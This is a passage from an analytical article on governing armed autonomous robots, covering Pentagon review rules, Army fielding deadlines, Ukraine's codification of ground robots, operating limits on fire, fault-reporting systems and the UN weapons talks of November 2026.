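Written rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The group that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its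 ten authorised posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding. But the directive makes monitoring a condition of senior approval, and that condition will be hard to meet if project officials do not know who is responsible for monitoring.

### Project Agincourt and the Army's timetable

Project Agincourt shortens the time available for the senior review, though nothing published about the project so far changes the review itself. The target date for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability is 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to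 the memo.

Army guidance released by acting secretary Adam Telle on 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review. That year ends on 30 September 2028, so the Army has at most two years. An autonomous combat vehicle that only drives itself could keep the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If its gun selects people as targets, both senior reviews and all the testing have to fit into those two years.

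The project's leaders want combat performance to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Under the directive, however, "fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. A robot that selects people as targets would therefore need senior approval before it could be tested in combat.

MeriTalk reports that the project also aims to let each regional command choose its own mix of autonomous weapons. This makes military sense because the Pacific and Europe need different machines. But senior officials approve a weapon for a particular environment and set of targets, so a robot approved for an empty island might need a new review before an army used it in a European town.

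Counter-drone weapons already have a faster route to approval. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September memo says lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials must use clearances that other services have already given. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to a joint task force. A request unanswered after 30 days goes to the defense secretary's office. These rules make approval easier than refusal, which is acceptable for a weapon that only shoots at drones.

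According to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo bans repeated safety reviews only if the configuration is also the same. A gun cleared to guard an air base would probably need another review before a service mounted it on a moving robot. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may fire at drones. The Pentagon issued a corrected version in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

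### How Ukraine puts a robot into service

Ukraine's Defence Ministry "codifies" a new model by giving it a stock number and admitting it to service. The state can then buy it in quantity. Units also get equipment from charities and directly from manufacturers, so a robot can reach the front without being codified.

Codification applies to a model, and a company that makes up to 20 small changes a month to its machines may soon be delivering something rather different from what the ministry cleared. Ukraine does not seem to have published a rule for ground robots like the American one on new reviews after substantial changes, though one may exist. Additional Protocol I requires Ukraine to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but not to publish the result.

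Front-line units do much of the practical checking. Brigades run their own trials, such as the 3rd Assault Brigade's live-fire test, and crews send complaints directly to the manufacturers. This works very well for faults that hamper the crew, such as a jammed turret or a bolt that shakes loose, but less well for harm to other people, such as local farmers, because they have no way to complain to the manufacturer.

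Training is less uniform than the equipment rules, because crews that write their own control software have to teach it to newcomers themselves. Such an army would find it hard to copy the American rule that each service must certify its operators, but it could still set a short common test. Before taking a loaded robot out, operators would show that they can lock the gun, recognise which mode it is in and stop a burst.

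Control over where the gun fires is weakest when a crew member sets the turret's sector, because a wrong bearing could include a position held by his own side. A second person should check the setting against a map. At NC13's crossroads, the absence of Ukrainian infantry also made a stray burst much less likely to hit friendly troops.

### Operating limits

Limits on where, when and at what a robot may fire can reduce the harm from a fault that testers never found. The American directive mentions time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". It gives no figures for these limits, so the commander has to choose them.

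A short time limit on permission to fire is the best protection when nobody can recall the robot. Suppose a robot has senior approval to shoot at drones without supervision, and permission to do so for a 48-hour watch. If the link fails at a random moment, the permission lasts another 24 hours on average, or five minutes if the operator has to renew it every ten minutes. The clock must be on the robot, because one at the operator's station could not lock the gun without a link.

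An area limit reduces the harm from driving errors and, if it includes a firing sector, from a turret that points the wrong way. It needs a margin for errors in the robot's estimate of its position, and it does not limit how far bullets travel. If the gun may fire at targets up to 1 kilometre away in a 30-degree sector, the sector covers about 0.26 square kilometres. A 12.7 mm bullet that misses can fly more than 6 kilometres, so the area at risk is at least 36 times as large. Positioning the robot so that a hillside is behind the targets would stop most of these bullets.

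A gun meant only for drones should not rely entirely on recognition software to limit what it shoots at. A switch can block the trigger unless the barrel points at least 10 degrees above the horizontal. If the muzzle is 1 metre above flat ground, the line of fire is about 1.9 metres high at a distance of 5 metres, so it passes over almost anyone further away. People on upper floors, on a hillside or where the bullets come down could still be in danger, and the gun could not hit a drone that came in very low.

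The minimum distance from friendly troops must allow for out-of-date reports of where they are. Suppose a robot's position is 40 metres off and its heading is 2 degrees off, which adds about 17 metres at a range of 500 metres. If the last report of the soldiers' position is a minute old and they are walking at 1.5 metres per second, they may have moved 90 metres. In the worst case, these errors total about 147 metres, most of it from the old report. When the link fails, the reports stop, so after a few minutes no reasonable distance is safe.

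Locking the gun until the robot reaches a set point prevents unintended fire on the way there, when the robot often passes through its own side's positions. The lock should open only if the robot is at that point and the operator gives a command. If position alone were enough, a false satellite signal could unlock the gun among friendly troops. The gun should lock again before the robot starts back.

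| Limit | Failures it contains | Failures it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Lost recall, orders that are out of date | A wrong shot while the permission is valid |
| Area and firing sector | Driving errors, a turret that turns too far | Misidentification inside the area, bullets that fly beyond it |
| Target type | Fire at people by a gun meant for drones | Fire at a friendly drone, harm from falling bullets |
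| Distance from own troops | Aiming errors and delayed commands near friendly soldiers | Harm to civilians, whose positions nobody reports |
| Gun locked until a set point | Unintended fire on the way out or back | Any fault after the gun is unlocked |

A robot that is allowed to select people as targets could stay within all these limits and still shoot a man who is surrendering 200 metres in front of it. Tighter limits make such an encounter less likely, but once it happens, whether the robot fires depends on the software or the operator.

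### Reporting faults and near misses

Somebody has to collect reports from across an army to spot a common fault, because each unit can see it so rarely that it looks like bad luck. If Ukraine's 25,143 ground-robot missions in August 2026 had been spread evenly over 167 units, the number using the machines in March, each unit would have carried out about 150. A fault that appears once in 1,000 missions would have occurred about 25 times that month, but each unit would see it only about once every seven months.

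Ukraine publishes its mission totals every month but gives no figures for faults. Manufacturers hear about many faults from crews, but a company has little reason to warn its competitors, even when they buy the same motor or trigger. The ministry already awards units points for documented supply runs, and it could also award a few for useful fault reports. It would have to limit how many reports earn points, or units would submit too many about minor problems such as flat batteries.

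American rules require data to be collected after a weapon enters service, but they set up no shared record of what goes wrong. The Senate's draft bill would create one, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Liang reports. The House bill would set up a programme to identify, track and fix problems with AI across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. The Senate version is more useful for armed robots because it includes near misses, and because a turret can move without a command for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the loose wire in the SWORDS robot.

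Civil aviation shows why operators need to share reports of faults and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Similarly, news of an earlier pin failure abroad had not reached South Africa before the Lohatlha accident.

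Two years after the TWA crash, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names and shares the lessons. The regulator generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. NASA was a good choice because it could not take away anyone's licence. An army would likewise do better to send reports to an office that neither buys robots nor commands the soldiers who use them.

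Fault reporting is harder for armed robots than for airliners, partly because mistaken shootings can go unnoticed. Protection for people who report mistakes also has to be narrower. The aviation system does not protect people from punishment for crimes or accidents, and an army could not promise immunity to everyone who reported a wrongful killing, because some killings may be war crimes. But the army could reasonably protect a soldier who reports that his turret moved by itself and hit nobody.

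Armies also have a good reason for secrecy. A report that a robot's software overlooks people under a certain kind of sheet would help the enemy until every robot had an update. Even a list of places where robots lost their link could reveal where they operate and where jamming works best.

But the argument for secrecy covers only some faults. An enemy can do little with the knowledge that a gear pin tends to shear, because he cannot make it shear. There is also much less to hide once every unit has installed a fix. Armies could share details immediately through a closed network of units, manufacturers and allies using the same equipment, and publish yearly totals later. Those totals should at least include uncommanded movements, links lost while the gun was armed, and known attacks on the wrong people. American military aviation already makes a similar separation, keeping some safety testimony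 confidential while a different investigation produces a public report.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Armies set all these approvals and limits for themselves, and no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention's five-day review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

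The states compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

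Progress is slow partly because the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, as Khaama Press explains. Votes in the UN General Assembly need only a majority. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations, but this did not overcome the objections of the United States, Russia and Israel in Geneva.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The rules would probably be stricter, but they would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties.

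If the experts produce a binding protocol in 2028, states will still have to ratify it. The Army's deadline for its autonomous combat vehicles is the same year, so its first models could enter service before any new international rule applies to them.
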